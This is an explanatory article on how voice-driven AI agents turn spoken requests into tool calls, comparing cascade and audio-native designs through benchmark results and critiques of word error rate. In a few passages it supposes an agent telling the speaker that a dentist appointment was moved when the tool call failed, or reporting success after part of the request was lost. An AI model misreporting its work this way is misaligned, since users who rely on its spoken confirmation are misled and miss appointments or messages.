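# From spoken instruction to executed steps: how AI agents carry out what they are told, and where they go wrong

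## What happens between a spoken request and an action

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that acts by calling software tools in a loop, reading each result before its next step. People now speak to agents as well as type to them. They ask a phone, a speaker or a car to change a booking or send a message, then turn to something else. The request goes through a series of conversions before it takes effect, and the speaker sees very little of this process.

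A microphone records the request as a waveform, which the system converts either into text for a text model or into a numerical representation that a model trained on audio can use directly. The agent then has to work out what the speaker wants, decide which actions to take and in what order, call the tools, read the results, and tell the speaker what happened, usually aloud. Each step relies on the output of earlier ones, so a word lost at the start stays lost unless something later prompts the agent to ask.

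A tool is ordinary software that an agent can use, such as a function that reads a calendar or one that sends a text message. The language model only writes a tool call, a structured request naming a function and its arguments (the values the function needs), and conventional code then executes that call as written. The model relies on a schema for its knowledge of each tool, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its arguments and the values they may take. The schema for a function that moves appointments might require an identifier for the appointment and a new starting time in the form 2026-12-15T15:30. The software can reject the call if the model writes "Tuesday afternoon" as the time, but the schema does not catch a correctly formatted time on the wrong day, so the appointment is moved to that day.

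### A dentist appointment

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. On Monday 7 December 2026 somebody says to their phone:

> "Um, move my Thursday dentist, no, sorry, the Friday one, to next week after three, and let Jon know."

The calendar has two dentist appointments that week, on Thursday 10 December at 09:00 and Friday 11 December at 11:00. The following week, the dental practice has openings on Tuesday 15 December at 15:30 and Wednesday 16 December at 16:00. The speaker's contacts include Jon Reyes and John Reeves, whose first names sound the same. The speaker means Reyes. The agent has five tools.

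| Tool | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| list_events | a range of dates | returns the calendar entries in that range |
| find_slots | the practice, a range of dates, an earliest time | returns the practice's free appointments |
| move_event | one calendar entry and a new starting time | changes the entry and the booking at the practice |
| find_contact | a name | returns the contacts that match |
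| send_message | one contact and a text | sends the text to that contact |

Anyone could check whether the request was carried out correctly by opening the calendar and the list of sent messages. The Friday appointment should have moved to either the Tuesday or the Wednesday time on offer, since the speaker expressed no preference between them. The Thursday appointment should be where it was. Jon Reyes should have one message giving the new time, and John Reeves should have none.

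In a successful run, the agent might treat "Friday" as a replacement for "Thursday" and call list_events for the current week. It gets both appointments back and picks the one on the 11th. It then calls find_slots for 14 to 18 December with 15:00 as the earliest time, receives the two openings and passes one of them to move_event. It can't message Jon until this point because the new time wasn't in the spoken request and had to come from a tool. This is why an agent has to read each result before its next step and cannot simply translate the request into a batch of commands. Finally, it looks up Jon with find_contact, sends the message, and says something like "Your Friday dentist appointment is now on Tuesday the 15th at half past three, and I've told Jon Reyes."

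For a person who is driving or cooking, the agent's closing sentence may be the only evidence of what happened. If the agent confirms the move when move_event has failed, the speaker will miss Friday's appointment and turn up the following week for one that does not exist.

### From fixed commands to free choice

For years before language models took over, voice assistants carried out spoken commands much more rigidly. A developer who wrote a function for Amazon's Alexa decided in advance which kinds of request it would accept (the intents), gave sample sentences people might use for each (the utterances), and marked the blanks the system had to fill from the sentence, such as a time, a city or a song title (the slots). According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, which describes this scheme, Google's assistant worked similarly, and a sentence outside the prepared scenarios ended in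 a state called NO_MATCH. By Amazon's count, Alexa could do 13 types of task when it launched in November 2014.

This design works very well for "turn on the kitchen light." The system has one function to run and one slot to fill, and it does so faster than a person could find the right screen. The dentist request would cause it several problems. A developer could define an intent for moving an appointment, with slots for the kind of appointment, its current day and its new day. But the request contains two possible current days, and the template has no rule for choosing between them unless the developer foresaw that speakers change their minds mid-sentence. "Let Jon know" requires a separate intent, and one of its slots is the new time, which nobody has chosen yet.

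The assistant would probably apologise, and the speaker would then move the appointment by hand. SMARTmania compares talking to these assistants to filling in a form by dictation, and says people gradually learned which words and word order worked and which requests to avoid. It cites YouGov polling from the US in 2025, in which the most common uses were still checking the weather (59%), playing music (51%) and setting a timer or alarm (40%).

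A language model receives the request together with the schemas of the available tools and writes whichever call seems to fit, so it doesn't need a list of sample sentences. "Push the dentist back" and "I can't make Friday, find me something later" may both lead to move_event, even if no developer thought of either. The model can also take in corrections and references to what the speaker said a minute ago. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made this kind of exchange familiar to the public, although most people were typing at the time.

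A tool's arguments are blanks to fill, much like the older slots, but the model filling them accepts a much wider range of phrasing. Older systems returned NO_MATCH when they didn't recognize a request, which was irritating but useful, because the speaker knew that nothing had happened. A model that accepts almost any phrasing will also write a call for a sentence it has misread, and the call runs if it satisfies the schema. Moving the Thursday appointment and texting John Reeves are both valid operations, whether or not the speaker meant them. SMARTmania gives a similar example, a request to tell Petr that the speaker will be late. The result depends on which Petr the model chooses, which app it uses, and whether the speaker sees the message before it is sent. The site adds that a generative model may interpret the same request differently on different occasions, and that it can fill a gap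 in its knowledge with something that only sounds right.

The older assistants could also fail silently. If the recogniser mistook "fifteen" for "fifty", the timer ran for fifty minutes and no error appeared. But the fixed list of commands limited the effects of such a mistake, because the system could do only the few things its developers had connected. For much the same reason, SMARTmania argues for keeping the old command layer underneath a freer conversation, where it could still control what runs.

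### Heard, understood, carried out

When an agent does the wrong thing without giving an error message, people have to work backwards from the result to find out why. It helps to ask three separate questions. Did the system hear the request correctly, so that its transcript or internal representation matches what the person said? Did it understand what the person meant? And did it then carry out the request as it understood it and report the outcome honestly?

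Errors at different stages can produce the same wrong result. Suppose a speaker asks an agent to move Thursday's appointment to 15 December, then says "no, sorry, the Friday one", but the agent moves Thursday's appointment and leaves Friday's in place. The recogniser may have missed the correction because a lorry was passing, so the later steps worked correctly from an incomplete transcript. The transcript may instead have been complete, but the model kept the first day mentioned. Or the model may have correctly chosen Friday, then copied the identifier of Thursday's entry into move_event. The calendar looks the same in all three cases, but the fixes are very different. A better recogniser, for example, would not prevent a miscopied identifier.

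An error in the message to Jon is harder to classify. "Jon" and "John" sound alike, so no recogniser can tell from the sound alone which spelling is right. That depends on the contact list and the agent's information about how people are connected. If the transcript has "John" and the text goes to Reeves, one person might reasonably count a hearing error because the spelling is wrong, and another an error of understanding because the agent chose between two possible recipients without checking. Anyone who reports error rates for a spoken system has to decide how to count such cases, and that decision affects the rates.

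### What consumer assistants do now

As of December 2026, the assistants from Google, Apple and Amazon all run on large language models and can act as well as answer, but each might manage only part of the dentist request.

Google made the most abrupt change. On 4 September, it began replacing the old Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones, according to Simons (2026) in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*. The old assistant remains for now on Nest and Google Home speakers and on Google TV, according to Clubic's *Google retire l’option pour revenir à Assistant après le passage à Gemini*. Infobae's *El Asistente de Google desapareció de Android* (2026) reports that Gemini on a phone can send messages by voice, create reminders, control lights and plugs, and work with apps such as Gmail and Maps, but still has problems, including errors in finding contacts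 and difficulty setting timers and alarms.

Both complaints matter because the message to Jon depends on the contact lookup, and timers were among the jobs that fixed intents did best. Infobae doesn't say how often these faults occur, so they may be common or merely conspicuous. Some people used to switch back to the old Assistant when a command went wrong, but Clubic points out that they can't do this once their phone has moved to the new one.

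Google has also let Gemini operate other companies' apps, in a beta that started on the Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones. In *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered*, Jacobs describes a recorded demonstration in which Gemini read a family's group chat about dinner, picked out what people wanted and prepared an order in the delivery app Grubhub. The user then reviewed the order and confirmed it by hand. At launch the beta covered a few food-delivery and ride-hailing apps, partly because other developers may not want an agent operating their apps for the customer.

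Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 14 September, according to its newsroom. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) described an assistant that searches a user's messages, emails and photos, takes account of what is on the screen, and acts across apps. A component called the "system orchestrator" links the assistant to an index of the user's content and to an "App Toolbox", both of which run on the device. The announcement is promotional and gives no success rates, but the examples that accompanied the release are fairly close to the dentist case. *Apple's new Siri AI*, in The New Indian Express, reports that a user looking at a sports team's website can ask Siri to find the upcoming home games and add them to the calendar, and can also have it send a WhatsApp message.

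The calendar and the message are more or less within reach. The step in between probably is not, for most people, because the practice, or the company that runs its bookings, would have to provide find_slots by making its free appointments available to Siri. Apple opened that route to developers only in November. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that the preview lets them add custom actions and multi-step skills and test them internally, and that submissions to the App Store open in spring. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports that wider control of Apple's own apps will also have to wait until spring 2027.

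Apple also will not let Siri AI shop or pay autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *iOS 27.3 gives iPhones agentic AI powers*. The same article reports that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said Siri receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day. Most of those are presumably simple, but an assistant that silently misread one request in ten thousand at that volume would make 250,000 such mistakes a day.

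Access to Siri AI still depends on language, region and device. It launched as a beta in English, and users had to opt in and sometimes join a waiting list (Mint, *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI*). French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were added on 26 October. In a statement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026), Apple promises four more languages by the end of the year and says that Siri AI is still unavailable in the European Union on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch.

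Amazon's Alexa+ dates from 2025 and uses models from Anthropic and Amazon's own Nova family. Amazon organises its abilities into what it calls "experts", bundles of systems, instructions and programming interfaces that each handle one kind of task, and has connected the assistant to services such as Uber, OpenTable and Ticketmaster. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* gives these details and reports many complaints from early users about inconsistent results that they have to double-check, poor memory, delays and trouble with hearing. In *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, Keith (2026), Amazon's vice president for devices, announced a range of tablets with Alexa+ built in. The Indian version accepts half-formed thoughts and switches between Hindi and English within a sentence, according to Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with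 AI powered features*. It can also send emails and point out clashes in a user's schedule.

An assistant can become much better at conversation without becoming any better at carrying out tasks. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice mode, which can listen and speak at the same time. When SMARTmania checked OpenAI's help pages, before Siri AI came out, the mode did not support connected apps or plugins. It could have discussed the dentist problem with the speaker and handled interruptions, but it had no access to the calendar.

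## Choosing between a transcript and direct audio

Builders of spoken agents must decide whether the language model receives a transcript or the audio itself. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model acts on it, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. An audio-native model takes in the sound directly and can call tools without a separate transcript. Some also produce the spoken reply, and researchers call these speech-to-speech models. In a hybrid, the model takes in sound but writes its reply as text for a synthesiser to read.

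The choice affects how long the speaker waits, how easily a developer can trace a mistake, and how often the agent calls the right tool with the right values. Researchers have been comparing the designs since 2025, and the results have shifted as the models changed.

### The dentist request by both routes

In a cascade, the recogniser turns the waveform into something like "Um, move my Thursday dentist, no, sorry, the Friday one, to next week after three, and let John know." The audio doesn't show how the name is spelled, so the recogniser uses "John", the more common spelling. A recogniser usually scores several possible wordings, but most cascades pass only the highest-scoring one to the text model. If noise from a passing lorry gave "Thursday" and "Tuesday" nearly equal scores, the text model gets one of them and no sign that the choice was close. The transcript also leaves out the speaker's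 tone and the pause before "no, sorry".

Some recognisers also tidy the words. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a 2025 write-up of a test for spoken tool use, prints three transcripts of the same request for Liam Neeson's contact details. Deepgram's transcript drops the opening "um" and has an extra "e" in "Neeson", although the recorded voice spells out the surname.

The text model then reads the transcript alongside the five tool schemas, as it would a typed request, and calls list_events.

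An audio-native model starts with an encoder, a neural network that cuts the waveform into short slices and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language model processes these numbers together with the schemas, which are still text, and writes the list_events call as text too. The numbers can carry pitch, loudness and timing, so the hesitation in "Thursday" and the firmness in "Friday" may still be available when the model decides which appointment to move, though whether it uses them depends on its training. The model also doesn't have to choose a spelling for Jon until it writes the argument for find_contact.

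A model that takes audio directly can't determine that spelling any better than a recogniser can, so either design needs the contact list. A text model that receives "John" can search for both spellings if it treats the transcript as possibly wrong, and Salesforce's researchers included an instruction to do so in the system prompt of every model they tested.

### Finding and fixing a fault

Suppose a user asks the agent to move "the Friday one" and it moves Thursday's appointment. With a cascade, the developer can check the log to see whether "the Friday one" reached the text model. An audio-native model leaves no such record. The developer can run a recogniser over the recording afterwards, but its transcript may not match what the model acted on.

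*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of complete spoken conversations from the software company ServiceNow, works around this problem by judging a cascade's text model against the transcript it read and an audio-native model against the words the caller was supposed to say. A mishearing can therefore lower an audio-native model's reasoning score, but not the reasoning score of a cascade's text model.

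A cascade also lets the developer replace the part that failed. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) measured how often systems filled in a tool's arguments correctly, using 6,134 synthetic spoken queries in English and six Indian languages. On simple requests in the five Indian languages other than Hindi, a cascade of OpenAI's Whisper v3 recogniser and Google's Gemma 3 27B got 41.2% right. With perfect transcripts, the same text model got 79.6%, so the recogniser accounted for most of the failures. Replacing Whisper with IndicConformer, a recogniser made for Indian languages, raised the cascade's score to 63.2%.

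KimiAudio 7B, the strongest audio-native model in that test, scored between 34% and 46% on the same requests, depending on the language. To make it understand Tamil better, a developer would have to train it further. Cascades also allow smaller adjustments, such as giving the recogniser a list of names that are likely to come up. Salesforce lists the lack of such controls as a drawback of direct audio.

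### How long the speaker waits

A cascade has to complete more steps than an audio-native model before it can reply. Jain and colleagues timed 100 spoken queries on a single graphics processor. For nine out of ten queries, the audio-native Qwen2.5-Omni 7B began its output within about 40 milliseconds, and a cascade of Whisper and Qwen3 8B did so within about 800.

That is a big difference, but Qwen2.5-Omni was hardly ever useful in the same study. It named the right tool in 83% of English cases but filled in the arguments correctly in only 1.7%, largely because it did not write its calls in the required format. After the first piece of output, the agent also still has to complete the call and wait for the calendar to respond, and the calendar's response time is the same in either design.

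Bogavelli and colleagues measured the delay in conversation, where it is more noticeable. On turns that involved a tool call, the three most accurate cascades averaged more than five seconds to respond. Two others averaged less than 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks correctly. Removing the recogniser did not guarantee a quick reply, since neither of the two hybrids gave callers a better experience than the cascades did.

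These figures probably make cascades look slower than they need to be. The researchers kept each framework's default settings for detecting the end of a turn and didn't add common remedies, such as having the agent speak before it calls a tool. If the agent first says "Let me look at your calendar," the wait is no shorter, but the speaker knows the agent is working.

### What speech costs in correct tool calls

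Early results favoured cascades. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used set of typed requests with known correct tool calls. For the audio version, researchers at Salesforce and the University of California, Berkeley, rewrote the requests as conversational speech, with fillers and spelled-out names, and used several speech synthesisers to record them. Audio-native models received the recordings, while cascades received transcripts from three speech recognisers. The researchers scored each recogniser's transcripts separately. Agents could check a spelling or a value with a simulated user without losing marks.

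According to Salesforce, cascades typically scored about 10–20% below the text version, mostly because they mishandled dictated names and values. Audio-native models scored even lower. In one failure, the speaker wanted to move final_report.pdf, but the transcript had a space instead of the underscore, so the model tried to move a file that didn't exist. The agent could have checked the name first without lowering its score.

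The write-up mentions GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as examples of audio-native models but gives no separate scores, so it's unclear whether all such models did badly or one weak model lowered the result. Rewriting the requests also complicates the comparison, since a request full of "um" and spelled-out surnames may be harder to follow even as text.

Jain and colleagues, in October 2025, also found that cascades did better than audio-native models. Across five kinds of English task, the best system was Whisper with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which filled in arguments correctly 60.6% of the time on average. The audio-native KimiAudio 7B reached 57.6%, slightly more than the smallest cascade, Whisper with Qwen3 8B, at 56.3%. On the simplest tasks, which offered only one tool, KimiAudio beat all three cascades. The other two audio-native models did far worse, which accounts for much of the apparent gap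 between the two designs. The researchers left out commercial models such as GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro to save money.

A fairer comparison gives the same model the same request in each form. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, May 2026) makes this comparison in work done at the business-phone company Dialpad. The researchers used synthesisers to read the user's latest message in existing text tests aloud in six voices, and left the tools and correct answers unchanged. One of the tests, Confetti, supplied 313 requests that call for a tool. They tested seven audio-native models on the spoken requests, and three of those models on all three forms.

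| Model | Original text | Direct audio | Transcript by GPT-4o-Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The scores are out of 100. The models lost between 1.8 and 4.8 points with direct audio and between 1.7 and 5.2 with a transcript. The two spoken routes never differed by more than 1.5 points, or fewer than five of the 313 requests, and neither design always scored higher. The choice of model mattered far more. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Live, an earlier model in Google's series, scored 23.1 on the spoken requests, 47 points below Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. A ranking of the two designs from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the models a developer can use now.

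A cascade can also use models that don't accept sound. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 75.9 on the text version of Confetti, the highest of any model Laskar and colleagues tested. If it lost as much to transcription as the models in the table, it would score roughly 71 to 74 on speech, about the same as the best audio-native model or slightly better. They did not test it in a cascade.

They also examined requests that a model got exactly right as text but wrong as audio. The most common fault was calling the right tool with a wrong value, such as a misheard place or date. This accounted for 57.2% of these failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni. But in a quarter to more than a third of cases, the model wrongly decided whether to use a tool, which better recognition of individual words might not fix.

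The small average gaps hide many of these failures. Qwen3-Omni lost the least on average but had the most of these failures, 329 across 1,878 spoken requests (313 in each of six voices). Presumably some other requests failed as text and succeeded as audio, and some failures earned partial credit. The scoring gives partial credit when a text value is close in meaning to the correct one, which is reasonable for a search query but too generous for a file name or the spelling of a surname.

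The wording of a request can matter more than the change from text to speech. When Laskar and colleagues made the Confetti requests vaguer, replacing names and dates with phrases such as "that day", Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points with no audio involved. The models could still use the earlier conversation to work out what the phrases referred to.

Tests on commands for cars, homes and wearable devices also gave a mixed result. For *Audio2Tool*, Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026), at a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, built about 30,000 spoken queries and tested open models on them in April 2026. On short commands such as "Open the trunk", the audio-native Qwen-3-Omni-30B chose the right tool 92.4% of the time, against 87.9% for a cascade of Whisper and Gemma 3 27B. On requests that the speaker corrected midway, as in the dentist example, the audio-native model again chose the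 right tool slightly more often, but it got the entire call right, including the arguments, only 24.8% of the time, against 44.1% for the cascade.

The cascade also did better on requests where a second person was talking in the background, choosing the right tool 50.5% of the time against 41.7% for the audio-native model. Direct audio should help with these requests, because the voices differ and a transcript may run them together. The two systems use different language models, so the cause may have nothing to do with how they process audio. At the least, an audio-native model does not automatically make good use of everything in the recording.

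### Accuracy and the caller's experience

Most of these tests end at the tool call, but Bogavelli and colleagues tested whole conversations in May 2026. A simulated caller phoned 12 systems about 213 problems in airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support, and each system attempted every problem five times.

To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the database in exactly the right state, keep its statements consistent with company policy and the tool results, and pronounce details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it had to reply at the right moment, keep its answers short enough to follow by ear, and move the conversation forward. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed for five of the systems, and the last column gives the share of tasks completed correctly.

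| System | Design | Accuracy | Experience | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | cascade | 50.4 | 0.7 | 60.9 |
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash + Conversational v3 | cascade | 49.0 | 2.4 | 73.6 |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | cascade | 20.5 | 27.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash + Gemini-3.1-Flash-TTS | hybrid | 43.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | speech-to-speech | 46.7 | 57 | 73.9 |

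No system passed more than half its conversations on both measures, and only GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed more than 40% on both. Cascades with more capable text models generally completed more tasks but responded more slowly. *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (Bogavelli et al., 2026), which described the first release of the test, had reported the same trade-off in March across 20 systems and 50 airline problems.

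Turn-taking, meaning when an agent starts and stops speaking, accounts for nearly all of the gap in experience between cascades and speech-to-speech models. The two did not differ as consistently on brevity or on moving the conversation forward. A developer might therefore narrow the gap by adjusting how a cascade times its replies.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed as many tasks as the best cascade, which the audio-native models in the early tests could not do. But what it told callers was less consistent with policy and tool results, averaging 0.36 out of 1 on that measure against 0.75 for the GPT-5.4 cascade. Part of that difference may come from the scoring rule that counts mishearings against audio-native models. Bogavelli and colleagues also point out that a system that finishes more conversations has more opportunities to break a policy.

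Neither design was reliable across repeated attempts. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy at least once in five attempts for 71% of the problems, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 28%. For the GPT-5.4 cascade, the figures were 81% and 22%. Trying each design once therefore gives a developer little basis for choosing between them.

Cascades and speech-to-speech models differed more clearly when accents and noise were added. When the simulated caller had a French accent, the cascades' task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 in the worst case. None of the three speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. With café noise added to the accent, the rate fell by 19 points on average for cascades and by no more than 5 for speech-to-speech models. The tests used one French voice and one noisy setting, so another accent might give a different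 result.

Noise still affects audio-native models. It made the speech-to-speech models worse at timing their replies. The version of *BFCL Audio* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports that noise lowered every system's score across about 6,200 tasks, by about 10% even for the best system. In the worst errors in that test, a system misheard a name or number and carried on without any sign of a problem.

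### Which design suits which job

A cascade is the better choice when someone may later need to establish what the agent was working from, as in a dispute over a bank transfer. It also suits languages with a good specialised recogniser, and tasks that need a text model stronger than any model that accepts audio. Users have to accept a short delay, or the developer has to work to shorten it.

Direct audio suits short commands and quick exchanges, especially when callers have accents that the available speech recognisers handle badly. It is less suitable for work that depends on dictated reference numbers, unless the agent repeats them back before acting. A company that uses direct audio should keep the recordings, because they are the only full evidence of what the model received.

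Laskar and colleagues advise developers to choose direct audio only if it improves accuracy, delay and cost in their own setting, and otherwise to stay with a cascade. Their results only modestly support defaulting to a cascade, since two of the three models did slightly better with direct audio. The advice that developers test on their own requests is sounder, and they should repeat the test when the models change. OpenAI's GPT-Live, for example, came out after the May comparisons.

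For the dentist request, an audio-native assistant would probably be better if it searched for both spellings of Jon. The speaker wants a quick answer and has no code to dictate, and the exact new time comes from find_slots.

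## Measuring what a transcript loses

A developer who builds a cascade has to pick a recogniser, and most published comparisons rank recognisers by word error rate. A scoring program lines up the transcript with a correct text, the reference, using as few edits as possible. It counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

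WER = (S + D + I) / N

The dentist request has 19 words. If the recogniser drops "um", the transcript has one deletion and an error rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. If it instead transcribes "Friday" as "Thursday", there is one substitution and the error rate is the same. Losing "um" doesn't change the request, but with the wrong day, the text model receives "move my Thursday dentist, no, sorry, the Thursday one" and will probably move the wrong appointment.

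A transcript with a higher error rate can lead to a better result. One that omits "um", writes "3" for "three" and spells Jon as "John" has an error rate of 15.8%, three times that of the transcript with the wrong day. An agent that looks up both spellings could still do everything the speaker wanted.

### What the rate leaves out

The error rate also depends on which text counts as correct. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live dictation systems on 106 English messages read aloud by one person. They scored each transcript against the script and against what the reader actually said, including repeats and self-corrections. On the messages recorded in a quiet room, Gemini's error rate was 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the spoken words. With a setting that tidies speech, the rates were 3.9% and 4.6%. The improvement against the script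 is clear, but the slight increase in errors against the spoken words could be chance.

Neither standard quite suits an agent, which needs the outcome of a self-correction more than its wording. When a speaker names one day and then changes it to another, tidying the transcript helps if it removes the first day, but if it removes the second, the text model gets no sign that the speaker mentioned two.

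Two recognisers with the same error rate may also fail in different ways. On the quiet recordings, Zoom's recogniser had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had 7.3%. When the reader whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, and almost all of its errors were missing words, while OpenAI's rose only to 8.8%. There were just 16 whispered messages, but Mansoor and colleagues found the same contrast in public recordings of 107 people whispering a set passage, with rates of 25.0% for Zoom and 2.1% for OpenAI.

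Two recognisers from AssemblyAI each cut off the last three or more words of four of the 16 whispered messages. If the dentist request lost its last four words, "and let Jon know", the rest would still read as a complete request, so the agent would move the appointment, report success and never write to Jon.

Some transcription errors arise before the audio reaches the recogniser. Many apps run a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether a stretch of sound contains speech, and pass the recogniser only the stretches it classifies as speech. Putting one in front of Whisper raised the error rate on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector discarded quiet speech. A developer who saw only the final error rate might replace the recogniser when the detector was the problem.

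Names are also harder to transcribe. Without its option for adding custom vocabulary, Deepgram's recogniser got 81.4% of the words in names right, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in the test, so the gap added only about 0.2 points to the overall error rate, but those few words often matter most for an agent's task. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test of agents that collect details from callers, reviewers attributed 42 of 81 agent failures to transcription errors, which spelling details out and reading them back are meant to catch.

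### Which words change the action

*SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the worse transcript had the lower word error rate. A speaker in a recorded talk said "you have not changed the story". One recogniser dropped "not" and scored 8.33% on the sentence. Another kept "not" but added "uh, well" at the start, and scored 16.67%.

Similar errors occur in medicine, where more is at stake. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians compare 298 patient utterances with faulty transcripts and judge whether each error changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate correlated only weakly with these judgments. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before they met to settle the rest, so no formula could have matched both of their initial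 judgments perfectly.

A tool call gives a firmer standard, because a program can check whether it is right. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, took 210 spoken requests from existing tests and made matched changes to the text of each. In "Set the temperature to 22", they might change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". Either change is one substitution, so the word error rate is the same. They then gave the original and altered texts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the tool calls it wrote.

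The middle column of the table shows how much the share of correct calls fell after a single change. The last column shows how often the call was wrong when the transcript contained an error of that kind, based on transcripts that three recognisers made of a larger set of 594 requests.

| Word affected | Points lost after one change | Calls wrong in real transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 | 48% |
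| Number, time or date | 21.9 | 34% |
| Name | 17.1 | 29% |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 | 26% |
| Another value the tool needs | 9.5 | 18% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 9% |
| Any other word | 1.4 | 7% |

The order is the same in both columns, although a real transcript may contain several errors, only one of which may have caused the failure. The sizes are harder to trust, because changing a number that the call needed turned only 51 of the 210 calls from right to wrong. One would expect nearly every correct call to fail, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why so many stayed correct.

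Even Whisper, the best recogniser in the comparison, lowered the share of correct calls from 82.3% to 74.9%, with a word error rate of 6.3%. A developer could not have predicted a loss of that size from the error rate alone, because the loss depends on which words were wrong.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for word error rate. A common one, semantic distance, converts the reference and the transcript into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far apart the lists are. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, found that word error rate agreed less with people's judgments of English transcripts than any other measure they tried, and that the best versions of semantic distance agreed most. They recommend counting wrong characters instead of wrong words, supplemented by semantic distance. But a transcript that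 most readers would call good may still contain a file name that doesn't exist.

### Talk2Agent

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a transcript by what an agent can do with it. Its tasks come from two existing tests of computer-using agents: WildClawBench, which uses the command line, and OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. A language model rewrote each typed instruction as something a person could say, with file paths and symbols put into words, and human reviewers checked that the task had not changed.

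People then read the scripts aloud. Ten speakers recorded all 60 WildClawBench tasks, and a pool of 98 people made five recordings of each of 351 OSWorld tasks, for a total of 31.82 hours. Half the WildClawBench recordings last longer than 113 seconds, while half the OSWorld recordings last less than 12 seconds.

The agent stays the same while the speech interface changes, so a difference in score should come from the interface or from random variation between runs. On WildClawBench, the agent was GPT-5.6-Luna, which attempted every task three times with each kind of input. The ± figures are standard deviations across those three rounds.

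| Input to the agent | Average task score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original typed text | 40.75 ± 1.67 |
| Text in spoken style | 36.39 ± 3.56 |
| Speech through Parakeet | 24.20 ± 2.76 |
| Speech through Gemini | 40.84 ± 3.36 |

For these runs, Chiba and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the scripts, because running the agent on all ten human recordings of each task would have cost ten times as much.

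Rewording the instructions for speech lowered scores by about four points before any audio was involved, though the spreads are wide enough that some of this drop may be chance. Using Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, lowered scores by another 12 points, well outside the spreads. With Gemini, a language model that accepts audio, scores were as high as with the original typed instructions and higher than with the spoken-style text from which the audio was made. The improvement over the spoken-style text may also be chance, or Gemini may have turned spoken symbols such as "slash" and "underscore" back into the characters a computer needs.

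The OSWorld runs did use the human recordings, and the losses were smaller. A ten-second request has fewer names and paths to get wrong than a two-minute one. As the agent, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 61.76% with typed instructions and between 55.44% and 58.87% with speech, depending on the interface. Parakeet ranked in the middle at 56.26%.

### Scoring a transcript without running the agent

Running an agent on long tasks is slow and expensive, and its score reflects both errors in the transcript and the agent's own mistakes. Chiba and colleagues therefore devised a way to estimate what a transcript loses without running the agent. They used the grading rules of each WildClawBench task to split its instruction into intentions, the smallest pieces that the grader scores separately. The 60 tasks contain 549 intentions, with 2 to 46 per task. A language model reads each transcript and marks every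 intention as kept, changed, missing or unclear. Changed and missing intentions both count as lost.

Counting the kept intentions gives a rough score, but it weights them all equally, and graders usually don't. Suppose the task is "Save the March total and the number of orders in reports/march_final.csv." The grader opens that file and gives half a point for each correct figure, or nothing if the file isn't there.

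Suppose the recogniser gets both requirements right but writes "march final.csv", with a space instead of an underscore. An agent that follows the transcript saves two correct figures under the wrong filename, so the grader never opens the file and the agent scores zero.

Native projection gives the same result. It scores the kept intentions with the task's own grading rules, then divides that score by the score for a perfect transcript, after subtracting any points that would be earned regardless. With the path lost, native projection is 0/1, or 0.

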